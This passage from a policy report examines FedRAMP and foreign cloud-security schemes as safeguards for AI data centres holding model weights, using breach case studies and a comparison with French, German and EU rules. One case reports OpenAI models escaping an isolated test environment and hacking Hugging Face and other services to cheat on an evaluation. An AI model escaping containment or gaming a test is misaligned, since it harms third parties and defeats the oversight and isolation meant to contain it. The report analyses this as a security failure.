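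According to *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026), the Homeland Security inspector general found in a more recent audit that over 75% of civilian agencies had missed a cloud security deadline set by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency. The inspector general also found that CISA had no power to compel them to comply.

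Agencies have carried out most of the auditors' recommendations:

- GAO lists 20 of its 25 recommendations from 2019 as implemented. The five open ones include better White House monitoring of whether agencies use FedRAMP, and more automation of FedRAMP's own monitoring. GAO's latest notes on them date from 2023 and 2024.
- GAO has closed all three of its 2024 recommendations as implemented. They concerned cost tracking, new programme guidance and encryption rules.
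- GSA had completed its response to the 2019 audit by September 2023, according to GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2023).
- Of the Defense Department recommendations, DoD OIG lists only one as open. It asks the Air Force to re-evaluate its authorisations for two systems.

Many of these fixes completed a missing document or rewrote guidance. They do not prove that officials now read the files or that assessors test more thoroughly. No published audit has yet covered the rules FedRAMP introduced in 2026.

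### Providers pay their assessors

A cloud provider chooses and pays the firm that tests it, so an assessor that reports too many problems risks losing a client. FedRAMP has acknowledged this potential conflict by encouraging assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence what they won't put in an official report. A former reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, the two firms that assessed Microsoft's GCC High, both told FedRAMP in confidence in 2020 that Microsoft had made it difficult or impossible to get the information they needed for a proper assessment.

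Kratos disputes this account. It told ProPublica that it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, that Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams, and that its talks with FedRAMP were not a back channel. Coalfire declined to respond. A former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos told ProPublica that Microsoft was paying for the outcome it wanted. Kratos denied this too.

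GSA says that payment does not inherently create a conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards, and that assessors should report problems in their formal findings. FedRAMP can also discipline assessors. It put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in loss of accreditation, because it thought the firm should push Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training.

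Even a determined assessor relies on what the provider reveals. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee accused of hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors and telling colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. The former employee has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which faces no charges, says it reported the matter to the government.

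Automated evidence under 20x could help with this problem, because it's harder for a provider to stage results that its systems produce every day for months than to prepare for a yearly demonstration. But the provider still designs the checks, decides which machines they cover, and pays the assessor who reviews them. For a data centre that holds weights, the developer or a government could remove the financial conflict of interest by hiring the assessor itself.

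### Agencies already depend on the service

FedRAMP let agencies use GCC High during the review, and its public marketplace listed the product as "in process". The Justice Department's approval encouraged other agencies to adopt it. Defence contractors also bought it, because the Pentagon required their cloud services to meet FedRAMP standards and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them. By the time FedRAMP reached a decision, a refusal would have disrupted the work of many customers who had no quick replacement.

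A foreign AI data centre could create the same pressure. Once an operator has installed the chips and a developer is running its models there, a government that finds a serious weakness would have to weigh it against an expensive shutdown. An assessment therefore has the most influence before the chips and weights arrive.

FedRAMP has recently demanded that cloud providers fix vulnerabilities faster. Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) reports that in July 2026 FedRAMP's director, Waterman, said companies that could not quickly fix dangerous vulnerabilities should not sell to federal agencies. He was responding to an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reports that FedRAMP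 expects providers to mitigate serious vulnerabilities in internet-facing systems within two to four days.

New rules support this demand. On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered civilian agencies to prioritise security updates by risk, and FedRAMP responded with a notice six days later, according to Lunato and Hughes, who write for a company that sells FedRAMP services. The notice described as insufficient the monthly scans that most Rev5 providers relied on. FedRAMP also dropped a plan to wait until June 2027 to make its new vulnerability rules mandatory, with a grace period until 2028. It can also set deadlines for particular flaws. In April 2026, it told providers that had found no signs of an intrusion to install certain Cisco updates by the end of 24 April.

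Microsoft's experience suggests that such deadlines will be hard to meet. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint software, according to *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley, 2026). A Microsoft manager said the model was finding bugs faster than the company could fix them. A data centre operator has less control over fixes, because it often has to wait for its suppliers to write them.

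Keeping a slow vendor out is also easier than removing one that agencies depend on. Waterman was already director when FedRAMP authorised GCC High despite his team's concerns about how quickly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities.

### A small central office

ProPublica reported in March 2026 that FedRAMP had roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. The Trump administration had cut the programme's staff and budget, while it was approving services at a record pace. Some people who had worked there described it as little more than a rubber stamp for industry.

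Conrad's reviewers spent 480 hours on GCC High without getting past one service. Spending the same time on each of the nearly 100 products in the 20x process in November would take nearly 48,000 hours, or about a year's work for the entire staff.

A small office also depends heavily on a few people. GSA put FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, on leave around the start of August 2026 after comments about the hiring preference for veterans, and reinstated him later that month, according to *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* (Will, 2026).

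FedRAMP hopes that automation will let a small staff oversee many services, while agencies make the decisions about risk. Software can check every day whether a provider has switched on encryption or installed an update, which two dozen people could not do by hand. It won't find an engineer abroad whom the provider has not recorded, or a connection missing from the provider's diagram. Finding those takes people with time to question the provider closely, and ProPublica reported that agencies, too, often lack the staff for thorough reviews.

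### Signs of a weak file

A developer or licensing official may first have to negotiate access to the file, since the Defense Department treats the information in security plans as proprietary. The file may follow either the old Rev5 format or the new one. In both, these signs should worry a reader:

- The boundary is vague. The file names a cloud service but does not identify the buildings and machines behind it, or omits connections to other systems.
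- Encryption appears only as a strategy or a list of products. The file should show each place where the system decrypts data, and who holds the keys.
- The file describes staff only in broad categories, such as "screened" and "non-screened". The reader needs to know who employs the administrators, which countries they work from, and whether their supervisors understand the work.
- The assessor gives conclusions without test results, or tested only some of the services that the customer will use.
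- The assessor reports no difficulties at all with a large, complicated system. It is worth asking for a conversation with the assessor without the provider present.
- Known weaknesses have no owner or date, or stay open year after year. If the provider has accepted a weakness, it should explain why.
- The approval relies on the number of existing customers, or comes with a warning about unknown risks.
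- Nobody on the customer's side has signed and dated a review of the file and the latest monitoring reports.

A single omission may be a clerical mistake, and how the provider responds when asked for the missing information is often more revealing. One FedRAMP reviewer told the Justice Department that the team had found a problem every time it managed to see inside a hidden part of GCC High.

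## What breaches of accredited providers show

After a breach, investigators can work backwards from the loss to the control that should have prevented it. Five cases are public in enough detail to do this, and to ask why the control failed and whether an assessor could have seen the weakness beforehand.

Each case involves a company that sells or rents an accredited cloud service, but in most of them the system that failed was outside the accreditation.

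| Case | System that failed | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|
| Signing-key theft, 2023 | Microsoft's Exchange Online email service, and the consumer login system that the stolen key belonged to | Exchange Online had a FedRAMP authorisation as part of Office 365; investigators did not report whether the assessment covered the consumer system |
| Microsoft intrusion disclosed in January 2024 | An old test account and Microsoft's own corporate email | None, because these were not services for agencies |
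| Capital One, 2019 | The bank's settings on servers rented from Amazon | Amazon's cloud had a FedRAMP authorisation, which did not cover the bank's settings |
| Google insider | Google's internal documents | None; the authorisations of Google's cloud services did not extend to them |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's internal test environment and Hugging Face's platform | None for the test environment, although ChatGPT has a certification; public accounts mention none for Hugging Face |

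### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read the email of senior US officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of federal officials and private experts. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. It had access to some of them for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

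The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. Login systems use these keys to sign tokens, the digital passes that admit users to their accounts, so anyone with a key can forge passes to other people's accounts. This key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a separate flaw that Microsoft had not noticed, business email accepted it too. With the key and the flaw, the group could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

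Regular replacement of old keys, called rotation, should have made the 2016 key useless long before the breach. Microsoft had automated rotation for business accounts but still replaced consumer keys by hand. In 2021 it stopped replacing consumer keys after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but it had no automatic alert for ageing keys, and the key remained valid for two more years.

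Every FedRAMP baseline includes a control on key management, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found that government requirements did not consistently demand sound practice in managing keys or issuing tokens. Other large providers had gone further than the rules required. Oracle gave each customer its own pair of keys, and Google recorded many of its tokens in a database so that it could recognise a forgery. At least one major provider already used each safeguard the Board recommended. All these companies sold accredited services to the same government, so an official could not have told from their authorisations which of them could lose every customer's data through one key.

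An assessor could have found a key that was past its planned retirement by checking a list of active keys and their dates, if the assessment had covered the consumer system. The flaw in business email would have been much harder to find, since Microsoft's own engineers had missed it.

Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but lacked the logs to determine how or when the key was stolen. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation. It told the Board in November that this explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until the following March. Until then, customers could reasonably have believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

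The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, through an alert that the department's security staff had written. The alert used detailed logs that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department had no such licence, and Microsoft could not give it the missing records afterwards because Microsoft had never collected them. The Board recommended that providers log all access to customers' business data, including their own access, keep the logs for at least six months, and give them to customers at no extra charge.

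An AI developer renting space abroad should settle the same points before it uploads any weights. It needs to know whether a single administrative key could open several tenants' storage, how old the operator's keys are, and which logs it will receive. It should also agree with the operator on how thefts will be reported, because some victims of the 2023 intrusion mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam and ignored them.

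### Microsoft's own mailboxes

A few months later, a group that the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service got into Microsoft's corporate email. The intrusion began in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it on 12 January 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). The group got into the mailboxes of senior executives and of legal and cybersecurity staff, and took some of their messages and documents.

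In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached its source code. By March, it had found that the group was using information from the stolen mail to break in further and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. It still had no evidence that the group had compromised the customer-facing systems Microsoft hosts.

Customers were still affected, because some had emailed passwords and other secrets to Microsoft. The group also took Microsoft's correspondence with federal agencies. In response, CISA's emergency directive *ED 24-02* ordered the affected agencies to work out what the stolen messages contained and replace any compromised credentials. CISA considered the theft "a grave and unacceptable risk to agencies".

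The intruders got in through an old test account that did not have multi-factor login, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft*. Multi-factor login is a basic control, and Microsoft said its current policy would require it on a similar account. The company declined to tell TechTarget why the old account had lacked it.

FedRAMP requires multi-factor login even at its lowest level. An assessor with a list of accounts could easily have found that the test account lacked it, but would have had no reason to examine an account that was not part of a government service.

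The same thing could happen at a data centre that holds weights. A developer's engineers might email the operator's support staff a password, a network diagram or a schedule for moving a model. The operator's ordinary office email would contain information that helps a thief reach the weights, even if the machines passed every test. Under FedRAMP's 2026 rules on scope, an assessor could argue that a mailbox full of customers' credentials belongs inside the boundary. A contract for weights could state this explicitly, or forbid staff to email secrets.

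### Capital One's settings on Amazon's cloud

Capital One, a large US bank, misconfigured a firewall on servers it rented from Amazon, and in March 2019 an outsider got past it. She copied personal data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada, according to *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach* by Neto, Madnick and colleagues. The data included about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 linked bank account numbers, according to the National Law Review's *Capital One Settles with Bank Regulator for $80M for Data Breach*.

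Capital One learned of the theft four months later, when a stranger emailed to say that its data was on a public website. The bank encrypted data as standard practice, but said that the unauthorised access had also allowed the intruder to decrypt it. Encrypted weights have the same weakness, because the system will decrypt them for an intruder who takes over an account authorised to read them.

Amazon's authorisation could not have prevented this breach. Under the shared responsibility model, the bank was responsible for the firewall, so an assessor working for Amazon would not normally have examined it. Other customers had this kind of problem too. Prosecutors accused the same person of taking data from more than 30 other organisations.

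Neto and colleagues found signs that the bank had adopted NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide to managing security risks. They also quote an executive, George Brady, as saying that the bank had built a risk framework for the cloud before it moved any of its work there. But the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, fined the bank $80 million for failing to assess the risks effectively before moving major operations to the cloud, and for not correcting the deficiencies promptly (OCC, 2020).

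Assessors could have seen weaknesses of this kind, and the bank's own auditors had seen at least some. According to the National Law Review, the regulator found that the board had not held managers accountable for dealing with the issues internal audit had identified.

Anyone judging a foreign data centre therefore needs two assessments, one of the operator and one of the developer's own accounts and software. For the second, someone also needs the power to delay uploading the weights until the developer has fixed the problems the assessors find.

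### The Google insider

In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. Ding had taken thousands of pages of confidential information, which prosecutors said included chip blueprints and described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

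In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the convictions for stealing trade secrets, each of which carries a sentence of up to ten years. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

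The Ding case can indicate how well FedRAMP's controls would work against a similar employee, although it doesn't test FedRAMP's assessors, because Google's internal documents were not part of a government cloud service. Staff screening would probably have found nothing. Prosecutors said Ding joined Google in May 2019 and began stealing three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Limits on access help only when an employee doesn't need the information for work.

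The remaining safeguard is monitoring for unusual copying. An assessor could test this by asking a trusted employee to copy a set of marked files and seeing whether anyone noticed. The assessor would learn much less from reading the company's monitoring policy.

A weights file would be harder to move unnoticed than several thousand pages of documents. But the documents got out even though the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

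The split verdict also matters for a data centre abroad. Even after an investigation and an 11-day trial, the evidence did not establish that Ding had meant to help a foreign government. An operator will probably know even less about a technician's motives while a theft is under way, so its safeguards have to stop unauthorised copying whether the technician is acting for a state, a competitor or themselves.

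### The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that two of the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. They also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's technical report.

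The models reached Hugging Face's internal systems through a security flaw. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face closed the openings, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and found no sign that the models had altered any public models or datasets. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI later confirmed that its models had also broken into four accounts at four publicly available services, but it had found nothing else as severe as the compromise of Hugging Face's platform.

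Isolation was the main control that failed at OpenAI. FedRAMP calls this boundary protection, which means limiting a system's connections to the outside world. OpenAI had such limits, but its models got around them. Monitoring worked better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that security teams at both companies noticed the activity and that Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its models as the source five days later.

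A FedRAMP assessor would have had no reason to examine a test environment that held no federal data. An assessor with a wider remit could have asked a skilled team to try to break out of the environment. This might have exposed the weakness, although a human team working for a few weeks could still miss a route that a very capable model finds.

In the other four cases, a person broke in or abused a position of trust, but here the attack came from a job that the company itself chose to run. At a rented data centre, a similar job could threaten the operator, the other tenants and companies elsewhere on the internet. The operator would need to restrict what each tenant's jobs can reach, even when the tenant is honest and pays for the machines. OpenAI expects the tighter security of its test environment to slow its research while it fixes the flaws, and restrictions on tenants could slow their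 work too.

### Attacks that accreditation may have prevented

A defender of FedRAMP could object that these breaches prove little about the scheme. Large cloud providers hold so much valuable data that they would suffer some breaches under any rules. The public also hears about breaches but rarely about attacks that failed because a provider met a FedRAMP requirement, since no one counts them.

The objection is right that five cases, well known because they went badly, cannot show how often accredited services fail or whether other services fail more often. The intrusion into Microsoft's corporate email even gives the defender some support, because the intruders used an account without multi-factor login. FedRAMP would have required multi-factor login if the account had been part of an accredited service.

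The objection is much weaker against the signing-key case. The Cyber Safety Review Board reached its conclusion by comparing Microsoft's safeguards with those of its competitors and examining what the government's rules required, not by counting breaches. However many other attacks FedRAMP has prevented, its rules allowed an important weakness that other providers had already addressed.

Accredited providers may also have had failures that were never detected or disclosed. The State Department noticed the 2023 intrusion because it had paid for better logs, which few if any other victims had done. The Board also found that cloud providers do not always disclose flaws they can fix without customers doing anything.

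Better records could settle much of the argument. All providers, accredited or not, would have to report every serious incident so that researchers could compare similar services, or the same service before and after accreditation. Researchers would need to allow for differences in size and in how attractive each service is to attackers, and for the possibility that companies seeking accreditation were already more careful. The Board recommended that US cloud providers report all suspected attacks by state-linked groups, even where no law requires it.

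For each incident, investigators would also need to record whether the baseline included the control that failed, whether the system was inside the authorisation boundary, and whether the last assessor had passed that control. If the baseline lacked the control, the list of requirements needs to change. If the system was outside the boundary, the assessment was too narrow for the purpose. If the assessor passed a control that was already failing, the testing was poor. FedRAMP could collect this information in the special reviews of authorised services that the Board proposed for especially high-impact situations.

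Incident rates would still be a weak guide to the safety of frontier weights, because few data centres hold them and a single theft could be irreversible. Suppose that 100 accredited AI data centres went a year without losing any weights. The true risk could still be as high as about 3% per site per year, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a site would have roughly a one in four chance of a theft within ten years. These figures also assume that the operators would have noticed every theft.

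Controlled tests would provide evidence sooner. A government could hire the same skilled team to attack accredited and unaccredited data centres, with the owners' consent, and place a dummy weights file in each. It could then compare how often the team got the file out and how long each operator took to notice. A bad result at a data centre would be reason enough to keep real weights out of it. A good result would be evidence of protection mainly against weaker attackers, because the team could not reproduce everything a state might do over several years, especially with the host government's help.

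## How other governments' schemes differ

A data centre outside the United States may hold a certificate from a local scheme, either instead of or alongside a FedRAMP certification. Germany, France, Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea all run schemes for the clouds their officials use. Their assessors test much the same things as FedRAMP's, such as access, encryption, logging and building security. The schemes differ more in what a provider receives at the end, and in whether anyone examines who owns the provider and which governments can give it orders.

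### Certificates, attestations and advice

| Scheme | Who assesses | Result | Renewal | Staff | Ownership and foreign orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 (Germany) | Independent auditors | Attestation, in the form of an auditor's report | Usually yearly | Background checks | No ownership limit; the provider explains which laws apply to it and how it handles official requests for data |
| SecNumCloud (France) | Auditors qualified by the national cybersecurity agency | Government qualification | Every three years | Checks on recruits; administrators must work from the EU | Limits on non-EU owners; protection against foreign orders |
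| IRAP (Australia) | Individual assessors endorsed by the government | Advice to the agency, which makes the decision | At least every two years | Vetting and access rules | Described in the report; a separate scheme for data centres examines ownership |
| ISMAP (Japan) | Registered audit firms | Entry on a government list | About yearly | Screening and training | The provider discloses its owners and the risk from foreign laws |
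| MTCS (Singapore) | Accredited certification firms | Certificate at one of three levels | Every three years, with yearly checks | Background checks | No ownership limit |
| CSAP (South Korea) | A government agency | Certificate at one of three levels | Every five years, with yearly checks | Operating staff must work from South Korea | No ownership limit, but systems and data must stay in the country |

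The rows for Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea describe the rules as they stood in 2025.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes C5, the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue, but independent auditors assess providers against it and write reports instead of issuing certificates. A Type 2 report gives evidence that the safeguards worked throughout a period of time. German healthcare has required one since July 2025, according to the audit firm Rödl & Partner (2025). Such a report can be more useful than a certificate for judging a data centre, because it describes the auditor's tests and any failures.

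The newest edition, C5:2026, has 168 criteria in 17 areas, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security adopted Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5:2026)*. It adds criteria on confidential computing, which FedRAMP's high baseline does not specifically require, and on separating customers from one another. Both matter for weights. Auditors do not have to use the new edition for audits that begin before 1 June 2027, so a tenant should check which edition an audit report follows.

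C5 is open to foreign companies, and BSI's *Cloud computing C5 criteria catalogue* mentions attestations for global providers. Germany covers dependence on foreign suppliers in a separate document, the Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy. BSI published these non-binding criteria in April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A)*. Readers can therefore learn little from a C5 report alone about who could put pressure on the operator.

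In Australia, assessments under the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP) are advisory. An assessor reports on how well a cloud service meets the government's security manual, and each agency decides whether to use the service. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, endorses the assessors but stopped certifying cloud services itself in 2020. There is no IRAP certification, even if a provider advertises one, so a tenant should ask for the assessor's report.

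South Korea's scheme, CSAP, was long a barrier to American companies because it required providers to keep government systems physically separate from other customers' systems. The government relaxed this rule for the lowest certification level in 2023, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon then obtained certificates at that level. A tenant told only that a provider is "CSAP-certified" would not know whether the provider keeps government systems physically separate.

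The Gulf states have their own requirements. Dubai's Electronic Security Center certifies cloud providers that serve Dubai's government, but G42's planned campus is in Abu Dhabi, a different emirate. Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority issued cloud controls in 2020 that reserve cybersecurity posts in a provider's Saudi data centres for Saudi nationals. US officials who want to limit foreign access to weights might see compliance with this rule as a risk.

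### France's limits on foreign ownership

French state bodies must protect particularly sensitive data in the cloud from authorities outside the EU. In practice, this means using a SecNumCloud-qualified service, according to Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). France is concerned about laws such as the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities order companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even when the servers are in another country.

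France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, added ownership rules to SecNumCloud in March 2022. The conditions in ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) include the following:

- The provider has its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU country.
- No single shareholder based outside the EU owns more than 24% of the capital or voting rights, directly or indirectly. All such shareholders together own no more than 39%.
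- These shareholders have no veto and cannot appoint most of the members of the provider's governing bodies.
- A supplier that is based outside the EU, or that a non-EU company controls, has no technical means of obtaining customers' data. This includes technical data such as logs, certificates and administrators' identities.
- The provider can keep the service running without that supplier, unless the supplier has its own SecNumCloud qualification.

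Suppose three American funds each own 13% of a French operator. Their combined 39% is just within the collective limit. If one fund raised its share to 14%, the operator would no longer qualify, even though each fund would still be well below the 24% limit for a single shareholder. The operator would also be disqualified if a fund with only 5% had a contractual veto.

The provider must also store and process customers' data in the EU, and run and monitor the service from there. Support staff outside the EU may answer customers' requests if the provider lists the tasks involved and controls and supervises their access from within the EU.

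FedRAMP has no limit on ownership comparable to SecNumCloud's, although it has proposed looking at foreign ownership for Class D. A FedRAMP assessor tests whether a provider's safeguards keep intruders and dishonest staff away from data. SecNumCloud also addresses the risk that a foreign court or government will order the provider to hand over data.

These rules exclude the American operators that US officials are likely to trust most. Amazon, Microsoft and Google cannot qualify directly, however good their security is, but they can supply technology to a European company that runs the service. The French defence group Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. The US think tank ITIF (2025) calls SecNumCloud one of Europe's most protectionist digital regulations.

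The rules certainly favour European companies, but they may also serve a security purpose. ANSSI's *Recommendations on hosting sensitive IS in the cloud* justifies them on the grounds that some foreign laws oblige hosting companies to hand over their clients' data.

An American developer gains little from SecNumCloud keeping its weights out of reach of American courts, because it already has to obey those courts. The developer has more reason to worry about the host state and other foreign governments, and a French-owned operator must obey French law.

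A US official could still use SecNumCloud's method to assess an operator in the Gulf or south-east Asia, with a different list of countries to worry about. The official would trace the owners, look for vetoes and board seats, and find out which suppliers could reach the weights. A tenant could also copy some of SecNumCloud's terms into its contract. The provider must tell customers within a month about any change that could affect its compliance with the ownership rules, and customers can leave without penalty if the service loses its qualification.

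ANSSI acknowledges that the qualification offers no strong technical guarantee against access by the provider itself, only contractual commitments. Customers who want technical protection must encrypt their data and control the encryption themselves. As under FedRAMP, such encryption protects stored weights better than weights in use.

### The dispute over an EU-wide scheme

EU governments have disagreed for years about whether a common cloud scheme should include rules like France's. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created a voluntary EU-wide certification system, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began drafting a cloud scheme called EUCS. One draft would have required cloud companies from outside the EU to form joint ventures with European providers. ITPro's *EU lawmakers drop sovereignty requirements for cyber security labeling scheme* reports that the requirement was dropped after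 critics warned that it would severely hamper foreign companies.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, objected to the change, arguing that the deleted requirements would have protected sensitive data from unlawful access and helped European providers grow. The final draft was still pending in February 2026, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026).

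The European Commission is trying to end the deadlock by separating technical certification from questions of ownership and foreign control. In January 2026 it proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act under which certification would rely only on technical criteria, according to Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026). In June it proposed a second law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, to deal with ownership and foreign control. The Commission expects work on EUCS to resume as a result.

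The second law would create four "Union assurance levels" for clouds that serve public bodies. The table summarises the main criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

| Level | Evidence | Staff | Control from outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider's own assessment | No citizenship rule | Allowed, unless the controlling country makes providers report software flaws to it before anyone is known to have exploited them |
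| 2 | Independent audit | In the EU; EU citizens if the customer requires it | Allowed, with safeguards against foreign access and disruption |
| 3 | Independent audit | EU citizens | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the controlling country |
| 4 | Independent audit | EU citizens | Barred |

At levels 2 to 4, auditors would go beyond a shareholding limit and examine every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, as well as loans, long supply contracts and other ties that might give an outsider control. They would also ask for diagrams showing where data comes from and goes, the kind of evidence that FedRAMP's reviewers never got for most of Microsoft's GCC High.

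Under the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the provider would still choose and pay its auditor. The act would bar auditors from charging fees that depend on the result, and from selling the provider other services related to the audit for a year before and after the audit. These rules would reduce, but not remove, the conflict of interest found in FedRAMP assessments.

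The proposal has some large gaps in protecting model weights. Its criteria cover software but exclude hardware, so auditors would not examine who designed or supplied the accelerators. In the audits, "customer" means a public body, so a private AI developer could rent machines from a provider with level 4 recognition even though the auditors had never considered the developer's weights.

One condition could also clash with US policy. At level 2, a foreign parent company's control must not oblige the provider to follow another country's sanctions, embargoes or similar measures, unless those measures are legitimate under EU or national law. If US rules required an American-owned data centre in Europe to refuse certain customers, its auditor would have to decide whether EU or national law accepts that restriction.

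Critics disagree about whether the proposal is too strict or too weak. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), several companies and organisations in the EU support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms operators, welcomes common criteria but wants them to be proportionate and not duplicate other rules. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion think the proposal would probably preserve the status quo. They point out that level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with large American providers, and that the Commission could later open level 3 to those providers by approving the United States.

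That approval looks difficult to get under the current text. Among other things, the Commission would have to decide that the country protects personal data adequately, and the country could not have laws that could force a provider to disrupt its service. The country would also have to give European cloud companies equivalent access to its public contracts.

In November 2026 the law was still a proposal, so no data centre could yet hold any of the four levels, and the ownership rules could change. Some members of the European Parliament want the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). But LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) reports that the final version may drop the advantage for European providers.

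### Why certificates rarely carry over

Even within the EU, a provider may need several national certificates. A French cloud company told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that it was obtaining equivalent certifications in Germany, Italy and Spain, although it already has or is seeking SecNumCloud for its services.

The first obstacle is that the baselines differ. One C5 criterion may cover several FedRAMP controls, so someone has to match them individually and test whatever is missing. Schemes with a shared starting point are not necessarily equivalent either. SecNumCloud builds on the international security standard ISO 27001, but ANSSI warns that its additional requirements make it different from that standard. Meeting SecNumCloud's requirements also does not prove that a service meets the French state's own security policy or the rules for restricted government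 information.

Some requirements are also secret or restricted. Australia's domestic security service, ASIO, shares its technical notes on building secure rooms only with officials and others who need them. A foreign government cannot compare its own standard with a document it hasn't seen, and an operator may not be allowed to show a foreign tenant the results of an assessment that used such a document.

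Governments also recognise different assessors. A large assessment firm can obtain approval from several governments, but it must carry out each assessment under the relevant government's rules. To accept a foreign certificate, a government would have to trust the other country's assessors and the officials who supervise them, which is hard to justify if that country's intelligence service is one of the threats.

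FedRAMP appears to have no agreement in force with any of the six schemes to accept each other's results. The main working example of mutual recognition covers products. About 30 countries, including the United States, accept each other's certificates under Common Criteria, an international standard for testing security products, up to a modest level of scrutiny. The EU has its own version, which was the only EU-wide certification scheme formally adopted between 2019 and early 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification*. These certificates can support trust in a firewall or a chip that stores keys, but they do not cover how a data centre operator installs the product or who has access to it.

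The Cloud and AI Development Act would allow whole cloud services to be recognised across the EU. The authority in the provider's home country would have 60 days to examine the evidence, and the other countries would then have 60 days to object. If they could not agree, the Commission would decide. Until EUCS exists, providers could use national certificates for the cybersecurity part of the assessment. The draft refers to certificates from a national authority, which fits SecNumCloud better than C5, because C5 reports come from auditors.

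Even without mutual recognition, a tenant can reuse some of the evidence. A recent C5 report may contain reliable tests of encryption, logging and entry controls, if it covers the building and machines that will hold the weights. The tenant's own assessor could check those tests against FedRAMP's controls and spend most of the visit on what the German auditor did not examine, starting with the accelerators and the operator's owners.

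## What changes when the data centre is abroad

When a government accredits a data centre on its own soil, it can assume that the local courts and police answer to it, that its armed forces protect the building, and that it can vet the staff, punish the owners and inspect the suppliers. Lists of controls barely mention these conditions because they hardly vary between domestic sites. At a foreign site, someone has to check each of them.

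Brookings groups the added risks under theft and sabotage, jurisdiction, long-term dependency and physical vulnerability. It considers which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions, rather than whether foreign hosting is acceptable in general.

### FedRAMP's rule on location

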